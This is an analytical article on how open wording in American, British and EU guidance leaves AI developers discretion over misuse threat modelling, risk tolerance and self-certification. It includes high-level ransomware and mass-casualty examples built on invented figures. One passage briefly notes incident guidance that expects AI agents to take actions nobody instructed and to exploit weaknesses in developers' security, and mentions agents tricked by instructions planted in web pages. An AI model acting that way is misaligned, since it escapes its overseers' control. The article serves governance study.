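# Vague terms in government guidance on AI misuse threat modelling, and the discretion they leave to developers

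## What do governments ask of developers who model AI misuse, and where is the wording open?

AI developers use "threat modelling" to mean working out who could misuse an AI model, what steps they would take, how much the model would help them, and what harm could result. The resulting account is a threat model. The practice is older than language models, and *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) traces it to cybersecurity and national security.

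American, British and European authorities now ask developers of the most capable AI models to carry out misuse threat modelling. Their requests mostly use open terms, such as "appropriate", "state of the art", "reasonably foreseeable" and "severe", which can't be applied until someone judges what they require in a particular case. This gives developers discretion to choose among readings. People who follow AI policy disagree about how much discretion developers have, how they have used it, and who can correct them.

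### A threat model, worked through

Suppose a small criminal gang with no gifted programmers buys ready-made malicious software to extort a ransom from a regional hospital. It has to find out who works there, email staff to trick one of them into giving up a password, get the software onto the network, lock the hospital's files and demand payment for the key. A language model could help a good deal with the early steps by collecting public information about the staff and writing each of them a believable message from the payroll office. It might also help adapt the software to the hospital's systems, but it would do little to help the gang collect the money. The hospital would lose access to its patient records and have to cancel operations, and patients might die.

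That story has an actor, a chain of steps, a contribution from the model and a harm. The same four parts appear in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST calls each such story a threat profile and advises developers to draw up a list of them before training a model.

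The third part, the model's contribution, takes the most care to assess. The gang could send crude emails without any AI. According to the U.S. AI Safety Institute, targeted emails may succeed more often than generic ones but take longer to write, so the model mostly saves the gang time, letting it send a hundred tailored messages with the effort one used to take. The comparison also has to include other existing tools. If a free, downloadable model writes equally good emails, then even if the emails look alarming, the new model's marginal risk (the risk it adds beyond what existing tools already allow) is close to zero for this scenario.

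A developer who has written this profile knows roughly what to test. It could compare how well people with the gang's level of skill write such emails with and without the model. The profile also indicates how reliable the model would have to be. A gang that sends hundreds of emails can tolerate many failures, while an intruder attacking a closely watched network may get only one attempt. The developer might also use the profile to choose safeguards, such as watching for accounts that produce personalised messages in bulk.

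If the attackers are a state's hackers who want to sabotage a power grid, rather than a gang, the useful test is whether the model can find unknown flaws in hardened software such as operating systems and firewalls. These hackers might also try to steal the model, so the developer has to think about protecting its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. On chemical and biological misuse, the U.S. AI Safety Institute says developers may not need the strongest protection for weights unless their threat assessment identifies sophisticated, well-resourced actors. Developers are therefore unlikely to create a specific test or safeguard for a threat they leave out of their threat model.

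Developers describe their own work in similar terms. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), Anthropic maps actors, attack pathways and harms to judge whether a model is nearing a dangerous level of capability, then maps how an adversary could misuse the system once it is in use. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* ties the company's evaluations and safeguards to threat scenarios that it identifies in exercises with its own experts and, "where appropriate", outside ones.

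### The documents and their legal force

According to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, most companies' safety frameworks remain voluntary, and only a few jurisdictions have begun to formalise requirements in law. These frameworks are published policies that set out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and how it will respond.

Besides NIST's draft, three documents matter most here. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out a five-step procedure for checking the technical measures that keep users from getting harmful help from a model. The EU's AI Act sets binding duties, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lays out one way to meet them. The code addresses misuse in its Safety and Security chapter.

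| Document | Date | Issuer | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-1 | Second public draft, January 2025 | U.S. AI Safety Institute, at NIST | None; voluntary guidelines |
| *Principles for safeguard evaluation* | Before 14 February 2025 | AI Security Institute (UK) | None; voluntary recommendations |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Enacted 2024; duties apply from 2 August 2025 | European Union | Binding |
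| Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | 10 July 2025 | European Commission; independent experts wrote the text | Voluntary to sign; a route to showing compliance with Article 55 |

NIST has revised the American guide once, after more than 70 experts commented on the July 2024 version, and called the result voluntary best practices. In a March 2026 update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models*, Werner (2024) still describes the guide as a voluntary draft.

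The European arrangement is harder to follow because it adds a voluntary document to a compulsory one. Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers providers (companies that put a model on the market) whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", which for now means models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. These providers must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, cites that phrase as an example of the Act's vagueness.

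Signatories to the Code promise to write systemic risk scenarios, which describe how a risk from the model might materialise, and to use them for "systemic risk modelling". The Code's glossary acknowledges that this is often called threat modelling, but avoids that name because it already has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. Signatories must always cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over a model, which need not involve a malicious user.

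The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and CSET reported that Meta declined to sign. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the AI Act and show by other means that they do.

Under Article 55 of the Act, providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard (a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request) is ready. CSET wrote that the Code offers a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a signatory who follows it has complied with the Act, but under Article 55 that presumption applies to providers who follow the harmonised standard. The Code's opening page states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance,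 so a signatory could in principle keep every promise in it and still breach the Act.

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### Five kinds of open term

Some of the wording is specific. Signatories of the Code must account for "non-state external threats" when they plan their defences against model theft. The glossary describes these as groups roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to one million euros on an operation, which leaves little room for interpretation. The terms below have no such figures, and they leave developers discretion in different ways.

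Evaluative words such as "appropriate", "adequate" and "sufficient" require somebody to judge whether a thing is good enough for its purpose. Signatories of the Code promise "appropriate" systemic risk scenarios, and the word applies to both the number of scenarios and their level of detail. One scenario about the hospital gang might be appropriate, or thirty might be, with separate entries for banks, schools and water companies. Under NIST's draft, a developer should record why it judged its list of threat profiles to have "adequate coverage", which leaves a similar gap.

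Signatories to the Code must also use risk modelling methods that are at least "state of the art". This standard depends on the best work in the field rather than the developer's own opinion, so a developer can be factually wrong about whether it has met it. But the field is small, and the companies that have to meet the standard also do much of the work that sets it. The standard changes as the field does, so a threat model that met it in July 2025 may fall short today although nobody has amended the Code.

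The AI Act's definition of systemic risk covers negative effects that are "actual or reasonably foreseeable", meaning those a sensible developer would have expected. No developer could plausibly claim surprise that criminals use its model to write deceptive emails. It is harder to say when developers should have started planning for an AI agent that runs an entire attack on a hospital unattended, because the phrase sets no date. NIST's January 2025 draft advises developers to consider models that could execute entire attack chains, which would make it difficult to plead ignorance now.

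**Words of degree.** "Severe", "serious", "significant" and "large-scale" imply a threshold but don't specify it. Under the Code, the risk of cyber offence includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious actors. Developers have to judge whether a model that cuts the gang's preparation from four weeks to three has a significant effect. Words of degree often appear early in a document, where they determine which harms a developer has to model. Under the Act, for example, a risk is systemic only if it has a "significant impact" on the EU market.

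The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests that developers weigh their safeguards against their own risk tolerance, meaning the amount of risk they have decided to accept, and document why a release fell within it. The developer therefore sets the standard and also judges whether it has been met. If one company would accept a single successful hospital attack a year through its model and another would accept none, both could truthfully report that they had stayed within tolerance.

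Signatories of the Code likewise set their own criteria for acceptable risk. They must justify those criteria and write them down beforehand, which, as CSET points out, makes it harder to loosen them just before a launch. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), submitted to NIST, listed risk thresholds first among its five proposed changes.

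In practice, a signatory of the Code applies several open terms together. It chooses its own acceptance criteria, estimates the risk with "state-of-the-art" methods, and must leave an "appropriate" safety margin.

### First say and last say

The developer is nearly always the first to interpret an open term in guidance on AI misuse, because it draws up the threat model, usually before outsiders have seen the finished system. Its interpretation is final only if nobody else is entitled to examine and replace it. In that case, the developer's own finding that its work is adequate settles the matter, which is what self-certification means.

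A developer following NIST's draft guidelines can decide that three ransomware scenarios are enough. The guidelines are voluntary, developers carry them out in a manner they "deem appropriate", and nothing in them entitles NIST to require more work on the list. The British procedure leaves developers similar discretion, since in its final step they decide whether their evidence is sufficient. The AI Security Institute sees value in showing the justification to third parties for critique, but those third parties cannot delay a release.

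Under the Code, the same developer must report the results of its risk modelling to the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, before it places the model on the market. The Act is binding, and the Commission can demand information, obtain access to a model or have it recalled. The developer still chose three scenarios, and may have chosen badly, but the Commission can overrule it. A word like "appropriate" can therefore let developers certify themselves under one document but not under another. If a regulator never uses its power to overrule, though, the developer's reading stands in practice.

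Defenders of open wording argue that AI changes too quickly for fixed rules, and that a list of required scenarios would soon be out of date. The U.S. AI Safety Institute described best practices for identifying and measuring misuse risk as still in flux. Critics reply that a company with a financial stake in a release will tend to choose a narrow threat model and then approve its own work. CSET reviewed companies' existing practices and found that acceptable risk was almost always left undefined. It thought it easy to see how commercial interests might interfere with caution.

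## How much do the American and British institutes leave to the developer?

Both institutes let the developer decide which misuses to model, how much risk to accept and whether its evidence is good enough. They advise at length on method but say very little about how good the result has to be. NIST more than doubled the length of the American guide, NIST AI 800-1, between the July 2024 and January 2025 drafts, but loosened the wording on several of the most important decisions.

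### Where the developer decides

The January draft groups twenty practices under seven objectives, which range from identifying possible misuse to disclosing how the developer manages it. Each practice comes with recommendations and a list of records worth keeping. The U.S. AI Safety Institute presents the practices as examples that developers can follow in the manner they "deem appropriate and proportionate", wording that was not in the July draft.

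Under Practice 1.2, the developer worried about the gang that extorts hospitals keeps a note of how it selected its threat profiles and judged them to have "adequate coverage". NIST doesn't specify who should make that judgement or what the list of profiles should cover. The developer could compare its list with a public catalogue of attack techniques, last year's incidents, or the results of a quick brainstorm by its own staff. Any of these comparisons would give it something to record in the note.

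Under Practice 2.1, the developer matches safeguards to the abilities it expects the model to have. It considers the risk in light of its own "risk tolerances", which may reflect legal obligations but are otherwise up to the developer. It can also revise its plans when its tolerance changes, and NIST gives the example of an increase in expected benefits. A developer that expects a model to be more useful may therefore accept more risk from it. People also weigh benefits against risks for cars and medicines, but here the developer doing the weighing also earns revenue from the model.

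Practice 5.3 then covers the release decision. A developer that can't adequately manage the risk decides whether to modify or delay the deployment. If it goes ahead, it records why it considered the risk adequately managed, including that the risk fell within its tolerances.

However, none of the twenty lists of records includes the tolerance itself. A company could write that the risk of hospital attacks was within tolerance without ever recording what the tolerance was, and a less scrupulous one could choose the figure after seeing its test results.

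### What narrows the choice

The four elements of a threat profile limit the developer's discretion somewhat, because it has to fill in all four and can't just write "cybercrime" on a list. Once the developer has split the hospital attack into steps, a reader can notice a missing one, such as moving through the hospital's network after stealing a password. NIST also points out that a single ability may need several profiles, since a criminal group and a state would use automated bug-hunting differently.

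The lists of records narrow the developer's discretion further. For each profile, the developer should record the tests it ran, the results, a representative sample of the test data, and the method in enough detail for someone else to reproduce it. For each red-team exercise, in which testers try to get past the safeguards as an attacker would, it should record the testers' goal, expertise, resources, access and time. Practice 1.3 adds a comparison between the developer's past risk predictions and the real-world effects of similar models, where that information is available. This may be the most valuable record, because a company that repeatedly underestimated risk would have evidence of it in its own files.

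The developer largely decides whether outsiders see those records, apart from the public transparency report in Practice 7.1. NIST describes the records as useful for internal record-keeping or for sharing. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties non-profit, warned in its comments that vague or high-level documentation can easily fail to achieve its purpose. It wanted NIST to explain what each record is for, because a note for colleagues should look quite different from one for outside critics.

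A developer may also replace NIST's practices with its own. In that case, NIST suggests keeping similar records and a rationale for why the alternative works at least as well. NIST says only that such a rationale "can be used", so providing one is closer to optional than required.

Appendix D, which covers chemical and biological misuse, is much more specific than the main text. It outlines three kinds of non-state attacker: an organised violent group with some funding, an individual with PhD-level expertise, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. Developers can rate each on scientific skill, time, access to materials and ability to use AI models. They can then rank scenarios by how severe the harm would be, how much the model adds to what the attacker could already do, and how likely the model is to get the attacker past a particular barrier.

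The advice on uplift studies, which compare what people achieve with and without the model, is stricter still. If participants get only a few hours for a project that would take weeks, the organisers should shrink the task or allow more time. They may also need to examine the best performers closely, because a few very capable participants could pose a serious risk even when the average improvement is small. When tests disagree, NIST favours caution. This advice rules out some of the easier ways to get a reassuring answer. For example, a company that gave novices one afternoon with a model and published only the average gain would have trouble claiming that it followed Appendix D.

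The developer still makes the important choices. A study needs enough participants to rule out "concerning effect sizes", and the developer decides how large an effect must be to count as concerning. NIST considers detailed threat profiles necessary mainly when a model may extend the chemical or biological abilities available to malicious actors. A developer that believes its model is behind the frontier can use a simpler comparison instead. Most of the appendix is worded as what developers "can" or "may" do.

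Appendix E, which covers cyber misuse, includes a small calculation, which is rare in this field. It suggests starting from the harm that a type of attack already causes, then estimating how much the model would increase it. A model might increase the harm by automating part of the work, making each attack more likely to succeed, or letting more people attempt one.

Suppose the model completely automates a task that takes up a share *s* of the time an attack requires. Each attack now takes 1 − *s* of the original time, so a gang can carry out 1/(1 − *s*) times as many in the same time. In NIST's example *s* is 20%, which gives 1/0.8 = 1.25, or 25% more attacks. If harm is proportional to the number of attacks, the model's marginal risk is a quarter of the existing harm. For illustration, if ransomware cost hospitals $400 million a year, the model would add $100 million.

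NIST warns that real effects are unlikely to be this simple. The true figure could be lower if each extra target is harder to break into than the last, or higher if cheaper attacks draw in new criminals. For rare disasters, NIST instead suggests multiplying the damage by the increase in likelihood.

The method gives a company a figure it can defend, but whether $100 million a year is too much depends on the company's risk tolerance. The company also picks the baseline. The same 25% would be a far larger sum if it were measured against all ransomware rather than attacks on hospitals.

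### What changed between the drafts

The July draft shows that NIST once considered firmer wording.

| Subject | July 2024 | January 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of a threat profile | Abilities of concern, actor, malicious tasks | Actor, chain of tasks, model's relevance to each task, harm | Tighter |
| Reach of the list | "Significant ways" of misusing the model | Profiles based on the abilities the developer expects | Looser |
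| Acceptable risk | A threshold for each threat profile, on record | Risk considered "in the context of" the company's tolerances | Looser |
| Effort to draw out abilities in tests | Systems "reasonably optimized" for the task | "Maximize model performance" | Tighter |
| Red teams | Rely on independent outside experts | Independence is one factor to consider | Looser |
| Release when the developer can't manage the risk | Modify, delay or cancel | Modify or delay | Looser |
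| Who receives details of risk management | Independent recipients with the power to expose failings | Other developers and companies in the supply chain, "as appropriate" | Looser |
| Advice for particular fields | Passing examples | Appendices on chemical, biological and cyber misuse | Tighter |

The most important change concerns acceptable risk. In July, the U.S. AI Safety Institute wanted developers to identify a level of misuse risk they considered unacceptable, set a threshold for each threat profile, and document the thresholds. The January draft has no equivalent. Under the July guidance, the company would still have chosen the thresholds and could have revised them later, but an employee, a journalist or a court could have compared thresholds documented before testing with what the company went on to do.

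NIST also redefined the margin of safety. In July it was a gap between the estimated risk and the developer's risk tolerance, so a developer using one would stop short of that tolerance. In January it became a gap between the estimated risk and the risk the developer anticipates in the real world. The new margin is a sensible allowance for error, but it no longer keeps the developer below its tolerance.

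Other edits were small and went the same way. The July draft called for "reliable evidence" that safeguards work before a developer depends on them, and the January draft dropped "reliable". The July draft said a developer without adequate safeguards might have to "not develop the model at all". The most drastic option listed in January was to delay development, although the heading above it still read "Stop developing a model". Among these general statements, only the objectives moved in the other direction, from "aspirational" to "target" outcomes, though a new footnote says developers may not be able to reach some of them yet.

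On the whole, NIST became stricter about how developers describe and test for threats, but less strict about what they do with the results and who else has input.

### What the commenters wanted

It would be easy to assume that industry lobbied for the looser wording and safety advocates opposed it. The comments don't divide so neatly.

Schuett, Williams and colleagues (2024), researchers at the non-profit Centre for the Governance of AI, told NIST that estimates of AI risk were still too unreliable to use in deciding whether a company should release a model. If an estimate of the number of successful attacks on hospitals could be wrong by a factor of ten, comparing it with an exact risk threshold implies more precision than the estimate has. They asked NIST to soften its advice on setting risk thresholds and to rely more on capability thresholds, which are easier to test. A capability threshold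 is a level of ability that a model may not exceed unless the developer has adequate protections in place.

They also wanted developers of the most capable models to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. NIST's January draft dropped the risk thresholds, as they had advised, which gave developers more discretion. But its objectives include neither capability thresholds nor safety cases, which would have reduced that discretion somewhat.

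The same researchers thought the definition of a "dual-use foundation model", which determines whom the guide is for, should "leave some ambiguity" because nobody knew exactly which models were dangerous. But they wanted it to clearly include models trained with more than 10^26 operations and clearly exclude models that only handle images. They estimated that developers had already released at least 180 models that met the size and training-method parts of the definition. Whether each of these models met the full definition depended on how well it performed at dangerous tasks. NIST kept the definition and added neither of the proposed clear cases.

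Industry groups asked for precision as well as flexibility. The Frontier Model Forum (2024), which the leading developers support, wanted NIST to adopt marginal risk explicitly. NIST did, and its *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists this among the main changes. The Forum also asked what counts as relevant expertise when a developer consults outsiders, and suggested virologists, microbiologists and others with laboratory experience. Appendix D partly answers this by recommending people who know both the science and the security side. Finally, the Forum wanted more caution about publishing test details that could help attackers. Appendix D now lists what developers might publish and what they might share only with a limited group.

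SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, complained that an organisation's own risk tolerance is "subjective". It feared this would lead readers to expect companies to reduce the possibility of harm to zero, which would be hardest on developers of open models because they have less control over how people use them. It asked for technical guidance on every practice, and for an "aspirational" label on any practice without it. NIST provided much technical guidance in the appendices but didn't label individual practices.

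SIIA also explained why companies argue over voluntary guidance. It said legislators had begun to build NIST's guidance into law, and cited Colorado's AI law as an example. The guidance's wording, whether loose or strict, might therefore later become law.

The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) made four requests, on subjects including incident reporting and systems of several AI agents. One was for guidelines that suit both closed models and open ones, whose weights anyone can download. NIST says it revised the guide to make it more useful and proportionate for open developers. The AI Alliance, an association that promotes open AI development, announced that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations, but did not name them in the announcement.

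METR wanted fuller technical guidance on elicitation and on robust safeguards, according to Pulse Augur's *METR suggests NIST expand guidance on AI misuse risk for foundation models*. The January wording is clearly stronger on elicitation, at least.

The comments on the January draft mostly asked for more precision. The Center for AI Policy wanted companies to determine what risk is unacceptable before they measure it, so that they could not fit the limit to the result. It also asked NIST to clarify which records developers should share beyond their public reports. CDT urged NIST to recommend independent experts for threat profiles, evaluations and red teams, since a company's employees have a strong interest in the result of a risk assessment. It wanted these experts to include social scientists, because technical staff may know little about how criminals behave. Both groups in effect asked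 NIST to restore protections from the July draft, although CDT considered the January version a marked improvement overall.

Two more submissions dealt with whether safeguards work. Hanke, Hopkins and colleagues (2025), writing for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, asked how developers would know which safeguards reduce biological risk. They proposed uplift studies in which different groups use versions of the model with different levels of protection. They also wanted NIST to link safeguards to levels of harm. That would have reduced developers' discretion more than anything else in these comments, because the level of danger would determine the protection required, whatever the company's risk tolerance. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025), drafted a new Practice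 6.6, under which developers would track the misuse they caught, the misuse they missed at first and the reasons some countermeasures failed.

### An unfinished guide

Comments closed on 15 March 2025. The guide was still a draft a year later, so no revised version has addressed the requests for a limit set in advance, independent experts and safeguards tied to levels of harm.

NIST based the guide partly on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025, five days after the second draft came out. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and made it the main point of contact in government for companies that want their models tested. By October 2026 NIST's centre was publishing as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Developers can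 still use the 2025 draft, and much of its technical advice has held up, but it is not a settled government position.

The centre's newer work shows that NIST can write more firmly. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA), sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents on long tasks with little supervision. Many of the instructions are concrete. Developers should limit an agent's network access, with a strict list of permitted connections where possible, and send necessary traffic through a monitored gateway. They should also build ways to cut off an agent's activity quickly, and assume that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses in the developer's security.

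However, this guidance covers a different danger, that of agents taking significant actions nobody instructed them to take. If an attacker tricks an agent into misbehaving by planting instructions in a web page, NIST, NSA and CISA don't count that as the primary cause of such an incident. The guidance doesn't cover the hospital gang's use of a model at all, so the 2026 practices don't replace the misuse guide.

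This document also leaves terms open. It defines a near-miss as an event that posed a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent" risk of an incident, and says organisations should set their own criteria and severity scores for both incidents and near-misses. The agencies list incident severity scores as an area for future work. But the document advises organisations to work with independent external auditors and evaluators, and one of its ten practices is to notify the government. A developer can disregard all of this without penalty, but the approach is closer to that of the July 2024 draft than to that of the January 2025 one.

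### The British alternative: write the requirement, then argue that you met it

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* has a narrower scope and a different approach, which consists of five steps. The developer first states its requirements: which misuse its safeguards must prevent, by what sort of attacker, and under what assumptions. It then describes the safeguards, collects evidence that they work, and plans how to keep checking them after release. Finally, it justifies its view that the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

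Under the British procedure, the developer writes the requirement that its evidence must meet. It could require, for example, that ten testers without programming skills fail to get a hundred convincing payroll emails out of the model in a week, or it could use two testers for an afternoon. If the institute prescribed content, it would set these terms itself. Because the developer sets them, it could show in either case that its evidence was "sufficient", and the word is only as demanding as the requirement the developer chose.

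That is a weakness, but the procedure still gives critics something specific to challenge. Outsiders can't argue much with a company that claims only that its safeguards are adequate, but if the company commits to testing them with two people for an afternoon, anyone who reads the requirement can object that real criminals have more time. Readers can also check whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion, separately from whether the requirement was strict enough.

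Schuett and colleagues saw the same advantage in safety cases, which require developers to explain why the steps they took are enough, as well as list them. Under NIST's draft, developers should also explain why their planned safeguards are adequate, how their tests relate to real misuse, and why they considered the risk adequately managed at release. But those explanations belong to three separate practices, and a company could write all of them without making a single connected argument that the model is safe to release.

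Neither institute's guidance requires a developer to get outside approval for its reasoning, whereas a signatory of the EU Code has to send its reasoning to a regulator that can reject it.

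## What do "appropriate" and "state of the art" require under the EU Code of Practice?

Together, the two terms set a much stricter standard for how a signatory analyses misuse threats than for which threats it analyses. A signatory must use state-of-the-art methods to model a risk, estimate its size and test for it, but the scenarios it applies those methods to only have to be "appropriate". A company could therefore do excellent work on the hospital gang and never consider a more dangerous attacker. Several later decisions also depend on the choice of scenarios.

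### The glossary's ladder

The glossary, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, defines both terms using a third, "best practice". Best practice means whatever the providers of the most capable models accept, at a given time, as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risks. The state of the art is the "forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology" and by definition goes beyond best practice.

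METR (2025) reads Commitment 1, the promise to adopt a "state-of-the-art" safety framework, as requiring developers to meet best practice and exceed it. Suppose every signatory tests whether its model can help write deceptive emails by having a few employees try it for an afternoon, and they all regard this as the best method available. The afternoon test is then best practice. If a university shows that two-week trials with paid novices predict real fraud far better, those trials become the state of the art, even if no company has run one. A signatory that has promised the state of the art can't then defend its afternoon test by pointing out that its competitors do the same.

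Under the Code, a measure is "appropriate" if it is "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A signatory can meet this standard through best practice, the state of the art or something newer. "Suitable" means that the measure has to work. Both a developer and its critics can appeal to "necessary", and the developer may argue that a thirtieth ransomware scenario would have added nothing. Recital (c) supports that argument up to a point, since it ties the degree of scrutiny to the size of the risk.

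Under the definition alone, a signatory could often copy its competitors and call the result appropriate. Recital (a), one of the statements of principle at the front of the chapter, makes this harder. Under this recital, a measure will often have to match or exceed the state of the art to count as appropriate, except where a signatory can conclusively rule out systemic risk with something less advanced. For example, a developer may not need a costly trial to show that its model wouldn't help an attacker if the model fails elementary questions about a dangerous subject, but it couldn't rely on those questions to rule out the risk if the model answered most of them correctly.

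The recital has limited force because it is qualified by "often", and signatories only "recognise" the principle, whereas they commit to the numbered measures. Still, it sensibly puts the burden on the company that chose the cheaper method. Measure 10.1 adds some force by requiring a signatory that relies on a particular best practice or state-of-the-art method to keep a justification for choosing it, and to give this to the AI Office on request.

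Under Recital (f), a provider's method should count as an advance in the state of the art if the provider can demonstrate that it achieves equal or better safety more efficiently. This keeps the standard from being tied to one expensive procedure. It also lets a company argue for its own cheaper procedure, though the company has to show that the procedure is at least as safe.

### Can companies hold the standard down?

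Providers could keep the standard for best practice low, because it depends on what they accept. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic risk rules. If a group that small accepted tests that take an afternoon, those tests would be best practice. This was a realistic worry in 2025. CSET cited a review in which fewer than half of the companies reported substantive testing for abilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. CSET nevertheless thought the Code went far beyond what the industry was doing.

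The state of the art is harder for companies to control, since research and governance outside the industry count towards it. If a university, a government institute or a non-profit publishes a better method, that method stays at the forefront even if companies decline to use it. The standard should therefore work best against a company that lags behind published work. If one developer publishes the results of month-long trials with novices, a competitor would need to explain why it gave its own testers only an afternoon.

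The standard is less useful when researchers don't agree on where the forefront is. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) sets out open questions in the field, drawing on a review of five research traditions, a comparison of two leading approaches and a workshop of 22 experts. While those questions remain open, a signatory could probably defend any of several risk modelling methods, including one that happened to give it a favourable result.

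Companies also have an advantage over outsiders because they can test their models before anyone else. If a company keeps a better method to itself, its competitors can truthfully say they did not know about it.

The evidence so far suggests that the standard hasn't led companies to adopt common methods. In October 2026, more than a year after the duties began to apply, GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* found that providers still had "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate, document and report biological risk. Their evaluations were difficult to compare because they used different methods, baselines and reporting formats. This doesn't show that any provider fell short, since several different methods can be state of the art. But the evaluations would be more alike if "state of the art" required a single method.

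### Methods and scope

The Code attaches "state of the art" to some decisions and "appropriate" to others, and the pattern matters for misuse.

| Decision | Standard | Place in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Number and detail of scenarios | Appropriate | Measure 2.2 |
| Tests of the model | At least state of the art | Measure 3.2 |
| Risk modelling methods | At least state of the art | Measure 3.3 |
| Estimates of probability and severity | At least state-of-the-art methods | Measure 3.4 |
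| Elicitation | At least state of the art | Appendix 3.2 |
| Risk tiers | Appropriate and measurable | Measure 4.1 |
| Safety margin | Appropriate | Measure 4.1 |
| Safeguards against misuse | Appropriate, including sufficiently robust | Measure 5.1 |

The stricter term, "state of the art", applies to technique. "Appropriate" mostly applies to how widely a signatory looks for risks and how much risk it will accept, the decisions in which its commercial interests matter most.

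Recital (a) only partly narrows the gap. The glossary ranks ways of working, so "state of the art" suits a method of testing much better than a number of scenarios. The recital is easier to apply to how a company drew up its list. A company that interviewed specialists and searched records of past incidents is in a better position than one whose staff spent an hour at a whiteboard, even if both end up with seven scenarios.

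### A worked example

A short list can greatly change the result. Suppose a company wants to know whether its model could help someone carry out an attack that kills many people. It considers two kinds of attacker, novices acting alone and trained groups. All figures in this example are invented.

For each kind of attacker, multiply the number of actors, the share who make an attempt each year, the increase in their chance of success with the model, and the deaths that a successful attack would cause:

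added expected deaths per year = actors × share attempting × (chance with the model − chance without it) × deaths per success

| | Novices | Trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | 1,000 | 20 |
| Share attempting each year | 0.1% | 5% |
| Expected attempts per year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of success without the model | 0.1% | 2% |
| Chance of success with the model | 0.2% | 10% |
| Deaths per success | 100 | 10,000 |
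| Added expected deaths per year | 0.1 | 800 |

If the company's list contains only novices, the model adds one expected death every ten years. Including the trained groups raises that to about 800 a year, with the same model and equally good arithmetic.

Groups and novices each make one attempt a year on average. The groups' chance of success rises by eight percentage points, 80 times the novices' rise of a tenth of a point, and a successful group kills 100 times as many people as a successful novice. The groups' contribution is therefore 8,000 times as large.

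The conclusion would hold even if the company had overestimated both the groups' gain from the model and the death toll tenfold. The groups would still add eight expected deaths a year, 80 times the novices' contribution. Experience wouldn't settle the matter quickly, because in roughly nine years out of ten no group would succeed even with the model's help. A company could therefore go several years without an attack and believe that its short list had been right.

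Adding scenarios doesn't necessarily help. Ten more novice scenarios of the same size would bring the company's total to 1.1 expected deaths a year and make its list look far more thorough, but the list would still miss nearly all of the risk.

### How an omission spreads

The range of attackers can count when judging whether the novice-only list is "appropriate" under Measure 2.2. The measure mentions only the number of scenarios and their level of detail, but it introduces them with "including", which under the glossary marks the start of a minimum list. The Code also lists the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors among the possible sources of risk for signatories to consider.

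The descriptions of the mandatory risks support the same reading. For both cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, the risk includes making it significantly easier for malicious actors to get started, or significantly increasing the impact they could achieve. Novices fit the first part, but the second seems to concern people who already have some ability, and a novice-only list leaves it largely unexamined.

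The list also fails one purpose of identifying risks, which is to let signatories decide later whether those risks are acceptable. A list that omits nearly all the expected deaths is no use for that decision. On a fair reading, then, the list isn't appropriate. But Measure 2.2 doesn't explicitly require the company to consider trained groups, and the company may sincerely believe that such groups wouldn't use its model.

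If nobody corrects the list, the risk modelling will have the same omission. Measure 3.3 requires the company to build on its scenarios with state-of-the-art methods, which could give it a very accurate estimate of 0.1. The company could still catch the mistake, because the same measure requires the modelling to take account of other information it has gathered, which can include incident databases, expert interviews and the results of open-ended tests. An expert might well ask about trained groups, and a conscientious company would then add them.

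Appendix 3.2 requires testers to be at least as skilled at elicitation, or drawing out the model's abilities, as the misuse actors relevant to the scenario. If those actors are all novices, that minimum is low, but testers must also use state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises the risk of understating what the model can do. They may have to adjust the model's tools and computing time, or train it further. A company that only entered questions a beginner might ask would meet the minimum but breach this broader duty.

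Good elicitation can show that the model is highly capable without showing who would benefit. The company might find that the model solves some expert-level problems, then dismiss the result because no novice in its scenarios would know how to use the answers.

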